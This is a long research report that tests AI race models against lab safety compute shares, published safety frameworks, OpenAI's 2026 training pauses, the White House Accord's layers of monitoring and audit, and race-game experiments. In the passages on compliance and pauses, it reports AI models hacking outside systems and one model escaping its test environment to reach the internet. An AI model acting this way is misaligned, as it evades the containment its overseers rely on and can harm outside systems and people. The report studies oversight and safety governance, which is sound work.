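In Dean and Larsen's example, safety classifiers use 4 percent of all compute, the same as non-capabilities R&D, so counting them would double the lab's safety share. Classifiers prevent harm, but they are also part of the cost of running a service that companies and governments will accept, as fraud detection is for a bank. They should be counted if the race model being tested is about precautions in general, but not if it is about research.

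### Proposals for standard figures

In November 2026 several researchers proposed that labs report their compute in a common form. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that companies regularly publish how much compute goes to AI R&D, safety R&D and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland mainly wants to make agreements to slow AI development enforceable, but the reports would also supply the missing data on the share of compute that goes to safety.

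Under the procedure Dean and Larsen describe, a company logs every job with its owner, chip type and running time, and converts the hours on different chips into one unit. It then sorts the jobs into categories, using AI classification and human judgement, and estimates how much compute is idle. Dean and Larsen imagine a report every two weeks, which would show how much the share varies from week to week. Each report would describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, so that readers could judge whether the "safety" label fits. An auditor has to confirm the split of the compute it can see, and that the company isn't using other, undisclosed compute.

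Even with audits, such reports might be too imprecise to measure a small safety share. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail if a company tried to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a lab's total compute, the error could exceed the entire safety share estimated above for Anthropic. An error of that size matters less for a limit on capabilities research, which takes up most of a lab's compute. Publishing the safety share could also inflate it, since a lab judged publicly on it has a reason to count borderline projects as safety.

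Anthropic described its measurements as prototypes and said that comparing labs would require common methods and independent verification. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data so that they can monitor the figures.

### A provisional range

The safety share is the least well measured of the five candidate facts. The only direct figure for compute is one company's own count for one week, but a fact needs more than one source and must persist over several generations of models to be admitted. The trend is also unknown. Conference papers suggest that safety's share of research is growing, and Finke's count suggests that it fell at Anthropic, but neither measures spending.

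The best available estimate is that in 2026 a frontier lab typically put between 2 and 15 percent of its research compute, or about 1 to 10 percent of all its compute, into dedicated safety research. The lower end is a guess that allows for labs that spend less than Anthropic. The upper end allows for Anthropic's 12 percent figure and some dual-purpose work. The range excludes OpenAI's monitoring overhead, the classifiers and most dual-purpose work, which would need to be added in a model that defines safety more broadly.

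A race model is inconsistent with this fact if its labs normally devote nothing to safety, or if they devote a third or more of their research compute to it. The data are not yet sufficient to judge models in which the share is between 15 percent and a third. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if the leading labs agree to slow down, so the range describes labs that are still competing at full speed.

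## Published safety policies: who adopted them and what they bind

Outsiders can see very little of what labs spend on safety, but developers have to publish their safety frameworks, so it is easy to count how many have adopted one. It is harder to tell how demanding a framework is, and harder still to tell whether the developer follows it.

### How adoption spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul, promising to publish their own frameworks. Four more companies have signed since.

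Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

| Date | Event | Companies with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the RSP | 1 |
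| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; sixteen companies sign in Seoul | 3 |
| End of 2024 | | about 5 |
| March 2025 | METR surveys the field | 12 |
| December 2025 | METR updates its survey | 12 |

The figure for the end of 2024 is inferred from the International AI Safety Report, which counted at least twelve companies in November 2025 and noted that the number had more than doubled during the year, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). METR had already found twelve in March, so nearly all the growth came in the first three months, probably because the Seoul signatories had promised to publish before the Paris summit in February 2025. Adoption then stalled, and METR's update of 9 December 2025, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *METR's analysis of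 12 companies*, still covered twelve companies.

Eight signatories had not kept the promise by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Several important developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, never signed.

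The adoption rate depends heavily on which firms one counts. The table below uses the groups of firms from Epoch AI's scores for 13 August 2026.

| Group | With a framework | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Has held the top score | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | none |
| Within six months of the frontier | the same three | Alibaba, Moonshot |
| Within a year of the frontier | the same three, Meta, xAI | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Thinking Machines |

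All the leading firms have published safety policies, but only half of the firms within a year of them have. The five that have not are four Chinese companies and one young American company. Moonshot and Thinking Machines are the least certain cases, because the only evidence is that METR's 2025 survey did not include them, and either could have published a policy since.

These Chinese companies have no framework in the sense used here, which is a company's own published policy, but they must follow binding national laws, local regulations and technical standards. Public self-governance documents are mainly an American and European practice.

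### What a framework contains

Most frameworks include capability thresholds, evaluations to test whether a model has reached them, safeguards the developer must then have in place, and conditions for stopping if the safeguards are not ready.

A threshold describes a dangerous ability. For example, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”* (2026), a Chinese news report, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

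Some thresholds are hard to turn into a test. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows 9-fold a year, and at double speed it would grow 81-fold (9²). Anthropic revised this threshold in both April and July 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

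Evaluation requirements have become less specific over time. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months and a margin between the tested model and the threshold equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. The 2024 version required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements, and dropped the fixed margin because the science of evaluation could not support a precise one.

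Safeguards limit what users can do with a model and who can get hold of it. Anthropic's current safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), include classifiers that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and protections against theft of the model's weights.

The condition for pausing matters most to a race model because it is the only part of a policy that could slow a lab down. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic committed in its first RSP to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

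### Grades for content

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on their safety practices twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. They graded each company against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged the grades. The framework grade covers how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for them, how it reduces them, and who in the company is responsible.

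| Company | Published framework | Framework grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | yes | C | C |
| Meta | yes | C− | D+ |
| xAI | yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | no | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | no | F | F |
| Mistral AI | no | F | F |

Companies that published frameworks received grades from B− to D for them, so publication is weak evidence of quality. xAI, which has a framework, scored only slightly better than Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none but got some credit for the rules they operate under in China. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds have no practical effect. They also criticised the better frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind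 could stop a release without senior management's agreement.

These grades are expert opinions about mostly public documents. The institute cannot check what companies report about themselves, and a secretive company could be more careful than it looks. The overall grade also reflects some of the institute's own priorities. For example, one indicator rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised, though this indicator belongs to a different area and doesn't affect the framework grades.

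### Following the policy

There is much less evidence of compliance, and much of it comes from the companies. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four shortfalls. It finished one round of evaluations three days late and changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy. Some evaluations omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and one set was not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

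Anthropic judged that none of these breaches posed more than minimal risk. It responded partly by doubling the interval between evaluations and removing the margin. It argued that rushed tests are worse tests, which is reasonable, but a company that writes its own rules can always resolve a breach by relaxing them.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had a safety framework throughout that time.

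### Revising the terms when rivals are close

A company can also stay in compliance with its framework by changing it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

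Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It did so in February 2026 in version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

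Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen.

The new policy still contains two conditional promises to delay development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automating AI research:

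- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

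Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and careless, which is when racing is most dangerous. This may also be the most common situation. Leads between labs have typically lasted one to six months on public benchmarks, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was about to catch up. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not committed to doing so.

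Anthropic gave up its promise to stop, but other changes made the policy stricter about disclosure. The company now has to publish regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models and, in some cases, have outside experts review them. The reviewers receive nearly unredacted reports and can publish their disagreements. Anthropic also sets public safety goals and grades its own progress toward them.

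Version 3.0 is one of nine versions of the policy that Anthropic has issued in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Most changed little, but some mattered. In May 2025, for example, eight days before it first put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop. It argued that the main danger at that level comes from large numbers of people misusing a model, so theft by a few employees would add little risk.

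The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its work in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and that it would halt work on the model that did not meet tighter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited the July break-in at Hugging Face and set out the two-week training pause described earlier. Smaller training runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. 财联社 pointed out that the two weeks had probably begun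 around the time of the first announcement, so the two announcements overlap.

The pause is the best evidence that a framework can affect a lab's behaviour, because Astra's possible crossing of a written threshold was one of the stated reasons. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep going. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reported that its revenue had grown 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic.

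The pause's effect on OpenAI's releases is hard to see in the public record, though. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he still expected new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI might have released a later model sooner without the pause, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. Some Chinese commentators whom 刘 quotes suspected that "paused for safety" could become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened.

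OpenAI paused again the following month. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written digest of a Verge report, describes a halt from 20 September to all training, evaluation and tool use on OpenAI's most capable models, after one escaped its test environment and reached the internet. The digest is a weak source for the details, but a second halt within weeks suggests that the August pause was not a one-off gesture. The two halts also suggest that incidents prompt labs to act at least as much as thresholds do.

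Anthropic has held back a model too, by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to partner organisations.

### The Accord

On 29 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI's second halt began, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent the models from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and then an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

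The Accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start".

All six signatories were already among the twelve adopters METR had counted, so the Accord added no new ones. But it did address a weakness in the frameworks that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had criticized, the lack of independent audits and clear authority. If the companies carry out the outside audits, people may learn how well labs comply. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards.

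### Proposals to slow down together

The Accord does not address the pace of development. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these positions depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical terms that others could verify, and that no company offered to go first. The proposals also did not define what would start or end a pause.

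The autumn proposals were somewhat more concrete. Basu describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development, and his company, Anthropic, published the measurements of its own research discussed earlier so that labs could eventually monitor one another's pace. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested measuring this by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with Anthropic's own perplexity figures and an offer to collaborate. He objected that perplexity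 misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

The labs are therefore still arguing about what to measure, and as of early December none had agreed to a limit. As in Anthropic's revised policy, each company is offering to restrain itself if the others do too.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Any agreement of this kind would need people who can see what a lab is doing. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.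 These evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

Embedded evaluators could let outsiders observe compliance directly instead of relying on companies' own reports. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators are there at the companies' invitation. The arrangements are too recent to have produced much evidence, and they exist at only two companies, both among those with better grades.

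### How voluntary the frameworks still are

Lawmakers have begun to require safety policies, which the first companies adopted voluntarily. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, with fines for violations. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties in New York from 2027. The EU's Code of Practice, which includes a framework requirement for the most capable models, is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show compliance with the AI Act some other way.

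SB 53 mostly binds companies that had already adopted frameworks. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 percent of the compute that triggers the California law, and Z.ai's revenue is well below the law's $500 million threshold. The Chinese developers without frameworks could therefore stay outside the law even if they served American customers.

The American government has also intervened without a framework law. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release, although Newsday (2026) reported that participation was voluntary. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release. Nolan (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy that the government kept its testing rules private.

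The early period is the most informative for testing race models. Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, six months before California enacted SB 53, so that law cannot explain their decision. The choice was still not entirely free, because governments had organised the Seoul commitments and the AI Act was already law. Since 2026 the leading American labs would have had to publish something anyway, and the updates they issued as legal deadlines approached are weak evidence of voluntary care. The parts of a framework that go beyond the law are still voluntary. Anthropic, for instance, keeps its RSP separate from its SB 53 compliance documents.

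### The fact in testable form

All three labs that have led the frontier published safety frameworks within eight months of the first one. About half of the firms within a year of the frontier have published one, and those that haven't are mostly Chinese. The Future of Life Institute graded the frameworks of five adopters, giving grades from B− to D. Companies can rewrite their frameworks at any time, and four of those five have weakened their pledges to pause. Publicly known pauses have lasted weeks rather than months and have covered only part of a lab's work.

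A race model matches this record if its leading labs take some visible precautions without a legal duty, differ in how strict they are, and make the most burdensome precautions depend on what rivals do. It fails if leaders never accept restraint while rivals are close, since OpenAI accepted some in August 2026, or if a lab's promise to stop holds regardless of its competitors. Adoption alone is a poor test because a company can publish a framework with little effort and without slowing down. In a model whose only safety variable is the level of precaution, a published framework should therefore not count as a high level.

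## Laboratory experiments: how people act when ahead or behind in a race

Anthropic and OpenAI both tie some of their precautions to what rivals do, but we can't learn from their records whether falling behind makes a developer less careful, because nobody assigns companies their places in the race. Meta and xAI both slipped behind. Meta then spent heavily to catch up, while xAI rented out data centres, but the two companies differ in so many other ways that we can't tell how much their position influenced these choices.

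Experimenters can give similar people the same rules and prize, and start some of them ahead and others behind. Most race experiments study effort, and they often test the discouragement effect, the prediction that competitors who fall behind will cut their effort or drop out. An experiment published in July 2026 studies caution instead.

### Safe or Unsafe

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Some failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or never got a partner, so the main analysis covers 338.

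Each person played a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each round also paid a small amount, in units worth 2 pence:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
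| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, or £2, and tied players split the prize. Nine rounds of payments add up to at most about 22 units, far less than the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything earned in the game, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and losers faced none. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

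Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time anyway:

| Maximum risk | Players | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60 percent | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90 percent | 136 | 56.4% |

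Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that participants would be more careful in the 90 percent group than in the 60 percent group, but participants were not. At these rates of Unsafe play, a typical winner had about a one in three chance of losing everything in the 60 percent group and about a one in two chance in the 90 percent group. With samples this size, the experiment could have missed a small effect of risk, but probably not a large one.

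The 10 percent group chose Unsafe more often. But the researchers added this group after seeing how people behaved in the other two, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups. After the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

Players' attitudes to risk mattered even less. Before the race, each player picked one of six options, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70 units. Those who picked riskier options were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

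### Copying the rival or catching up

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. If the rival had chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 70. But in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the link is less than half as strong and just short of statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may arise because some pairs chose Unsafe more often than others throughout.

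The evidence for the title claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and in its simplest version, position has no clear relationship with Unsafe play. A relationship appears only when the regression lets it depend on what both players did in the previous round. The table gives the estimated change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step a player is ahead, from the version of the regression that also accounts for players' first choices.

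| Previous round | Odds of Unsafe, per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26 percent lower |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8 percent lower |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 19 percent higher |
| Both chose Unsafe | 23 percent higher |

Only the first row supports the title, and it is barely significant (p = 0.048). After a player's own Unsafe choice, being ahead instead goes with more Unsafe play. This case covers more than half of the rounds, since players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time.

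The design may partly hide any tendency for falling behind to make people reckless, because players' positions are not randomly assigned. A player gets ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, and each extra Unsafe choice is worth half a step, so cautious players fall behind because of their caution. Positions among AI companies are not randomly assigned either.

The rule that only winners can lose their money has the opposite effect. A player who is almost certain to lose can choose Unsafe at almost no risk, and Unsafe pays more in every round. Some people who were behind may have chosen it for this reason rather than out of fear of falling behind.

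The researchers also built a model in which strategies that earn more spread through a population by imitation. When imitation strongly favours the better earners, the model predicts almost no Unsafe play at 90 percent risk, while real players chose it 56 percent of the time. The researchers got a good match by adjusting the model until higher earnings made little difference to which strategies spread. Because they adjusted the model to produce this match, it adds little evidence about how people make these choices.

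Earlier tournament experiments provide some support for the link between position and risk. According to the paper's review of them, people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when more of the reward goes to the winner, although the results vary with the details of the contest.

### Do followers give up?

The drop-out prediction comes from the theory of patent races. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) describes races in which firms compete hard while nearly level, but the others drop out once one firm gets far enough ahead. The clearest test is *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), which assigned the starting gap between players and had 94 people in Montreal play ten races each. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round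 a player could invest nothing, buy one point for 0.2 units or buy two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each got an extra point, to represent learning from a rival's research.

Players started level, two points apart or four points apart, and those who had started a race ahead started a later one equally far behind. In theory, a follower who is two or more points behind should stop investing at once, and the leader should then coast to the finish on low effort. Followers actually gave up much more gradually:

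| Points behind | Followers who invested nothing that round |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 6 | 92% |

Among followers who were two points behind, 61 percent chose the highest effort. So did 73 percent of leaders with a two-point lead, although theory predicted that they would ease off. The figures for large gaps probably exaggerate discouragement, because players who had already given up were more likely to fall six points behind.

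Followers still put in the least effort on average, about 0.8 to 1.0 points per round, compared with 1.5 for leaders and 1.7 for tied players. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of their races, so followers had reason to be discouraged. Followers also put in less effort as they gained experience. Their average effort fell from 1.10 in the first half to 0.95 in the second in sessions that began with long races, and from 0.97 to 0.59 in sessions that began with short races. Beginners may therefore be too persistent when behind to be a good guide to companies that have been racing for years.

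Other experiments agree more about large gaps than small ones. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a multi-stage race in which investing more improves a player's chances of moving forward but does not guarantee it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap in the way the theory predicted, and Zizzo concluded that the experiment gave the theory only limited support.

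Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, studied races with many prizes and no fixed end, which are closer to the AI industry, where each new model starts another contest. The theory they tested predicts that small changes in the parameters determine whether competition continues or one firm becomes entrenched and total research falls. Players were far less sensitive to those changes than the theory predicts. In most versions the race drifted toward an entrenched leader, and investment was highest when rivals were close. Breitmoser and colleagues could explain much of this by assuming that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, without assuming any special desire to beat a rival.

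The AI labs that have traded the lead don't fit the pattern of entrenched leadership, though it reasonably describes their advantage over developers with much less compute. A lead in those experiments probably lasts longer than one in AI. In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Innovation Contests* (2019), the trailing player was more likely than the leader to pay for another attempt, because each attempt was a new chance to find the winning idea. Both players tried less when the leader's score was high. How much a gap discourages competitors therefore seems to depend on whether one success can close it. A single AI release often can, as when Claude Fable 5 erased a lead of about five months of progress.

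How much laggards invest also depends on the reward for catching up. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) had players pay for research that moved their technology up one step at a time. They varied how much players earned when level, with lower earnings representing stronger competition. Stronger competition should make level players invest more, because they have more to gain by getting ahead, and laggards invest less, because drawing level is worth less. Both effects appeared in the experiment. If AI companies with similar models compete away each other's profits, a laggard therefore has less reason to catch up, even if catching up costs little.

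Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which rivals could choose to cooperate on research. Players were more likely to cooperate if they started level than if one was ahead, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish. This is relevant to the labs' proposals to slow down together, since the labs are close in the race now but may not stay that way.

### From players to companies

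These experiments involved small amounts of money and lasted at most two hours. People may think less carefully about £2 than a board does about billions of dollars, and participants who will never meet the same rival again have no reputation to protect. Companies also make decisions through executives, investors and safety staff who may disagree. It isn't obvious whether this makes them more careful than one person at a computer, because a safety team can object to a risky release but investors can push for one.

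In the AI race experiment, the only harm was lost money, and only the winner could suffer it. A serious AI accident could also hurt rivals and people outside the race. A company might take more risks because others bear most of the harm, or fewer because it fears lawsuits, regulation or the harm itself. The experiment doesn't show which, so its Unsafe rates aren't reliable estimates of how often labs would cut corners.

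Players could also see exactly how careful their rivals were, whereas AI labs usually see little of one another's precautions beyond the published frameworks. If labs do copy one another's caution, they can accurately copy only the parts they see, and might wrongly assume that a rival is careless.

Players in Kassab and Xie's races also had unusually little to lose by quitting, because they saved money and gave up only a chance at the prize. But AI followers have customers and investors to keep. Z.ai and MiniMax earn revenue from models that have never been the best in the world, and they would probably lose that revenue if they stopped improving their models. This is a good reason to expect real followers to persist at gaps that would discourage a player in a laboratory.

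### Assumptions about behaviour in race models

Experiments best support the assumption that effort is highest when rivals are close and low when one is far behind. It held in the Montreal experiment and in the perpetual races, and Zizzo's results don't contradict it for large gaps. A modeller still needs to decide how many months of lag count as far behind, because the experiments measure gaps in points.

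The experiments undermine the stronger assumption that a small lead makes the follower quit immediately. Most followers in Kassab and Xie's experiment kept investing at a gap where, in theory, they should have stopped, even though they had less reason to continue than an AI company does. A model in which discouragement grows with the gap is more realistic.

The experiments give modellers some grounds for assuming that a lab adjusts its caution to its rival's latest choice, but much weaker grounds for assuming that a lab becomes less careful because it is behind. They also give little support to models in which players' caution rises steadily with the danger, since raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no visible difference. People racing for a large prize may be less sensitive to differences in risk than the players in these models.

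## Models of a race for one prize, checked against the record

In the simplest race models, each developer chooses its effort or its precautions once, so it can't react to being ahead or behind as players in the experiments could. The first to finish gets the prize. Economists wrote models like this for patents around 1980, and AI researchers later added the possibility that the winner's product causes a disaster.

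### Patent races without memory

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, had n identical firms race for an innovation worth V. A firm that spends x gets a hazard h(x), so its chance of having succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−h(x)t). Only the first firm to succeed gets V, and firm i's chance of being first is its share of the total hazard:

P(i wins) = h(xᵢ) / [h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ)]

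If three labs have hazards of 10, 10 and 5 percent a month, they win with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent, and the first success takes four months on average. In Loury's model, firms pay everything up front. In Lee and Wilde's 1980 model, they pay a running cost until one of them succeeds. The formula for winning is the same in both, but an extra rival makes each firm spend less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's.

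These races are memoryless, meaning that a firm that has worked for two years is exactly as likely to succeed next month as one that started today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that no firm can ever pull ahead under this assumption, so the contest is hardly a race. Taken literally, the model doesn't cover leads and lags.

The model of a race for one prize becomes testable if we treat each new ECI record as the prize in a small race, after which all labs start equal again. With N equally strong labs, a lab other than the previous record holder should set the next record (N − 1)/N of the time. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, a different lab set nine of the 17 records after GPT-4, or 53 percent.

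| Equally strong labs | Predicted share of records going to a different lab | Expected number out of 17 | Chance of nine or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 8.5 | 69% |
| 3 | 67% | 11.3 | 17% |
| 4 | 75% | 12.8 | 4% |
| 5 | 80% | 13.6 | 1% |

If the labs are assumed to be equally strong, the data fit two or three labs, and four or more look unlikely. But the labs were not equal, since OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records, Anthropic three and Google two. With three equally strong labs, there is about a 1 in 180 chance that one of them would set 12 or more.

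Loury's formula allows unequal hazards. If each lab's chance of setting the next record equals its share of past records, the formula predicts that a new record will go to a different lab 1 − (12² + 3² + 2²)/17², or 46 percent, of the time, which is about eight times in 17. This happened nine times. The formula passes, but the test is weak because the three shares came from the same data, leaving only the order of the winners to test. The count also depends on what qualifies as a new record. OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro were stronger versions of models that already held the record, and without them nine of 15 records went to a different lab.

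The timing of the records counts against the model's assumption of constant hazards. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the 16 waits from one record to the next averaged 52 days. With constant hazards, the standard deviation would also be about 52 days, and about a third of the waits would be shorter than three weeks. The actual standard deviation was about 24 days, and at most one wait was that short. Including GPT-4's year at the top raises the standard deviation to about the size of the mean, but only because of that one value, and the short waits are still missing. Records therefore arrive much more regularly than chance discoveries would, probably because a new AI model takes months to train and a lab that released one last week rarely has a better one ready. A lab's chance of setting a record thus depends on the time since its last release, at least within its development cycle.

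Loury also worked out how many firms enter. If research spending has diminishing returns from the first dollar, expected profit stays positive however many firms compete, so entry never stops. That version fails, since only three firms have held the record. If larger budgets are at first more productive, expected profit falls to zero at a finite number of firms, much like the earlier fixed-cost estimate of about three labs. The number then depends on the shape of h, which nobody has measured for AI. The model has no variable for safety, so it makes no predictions about the safety share or frameworks.

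### Does the winner take all?

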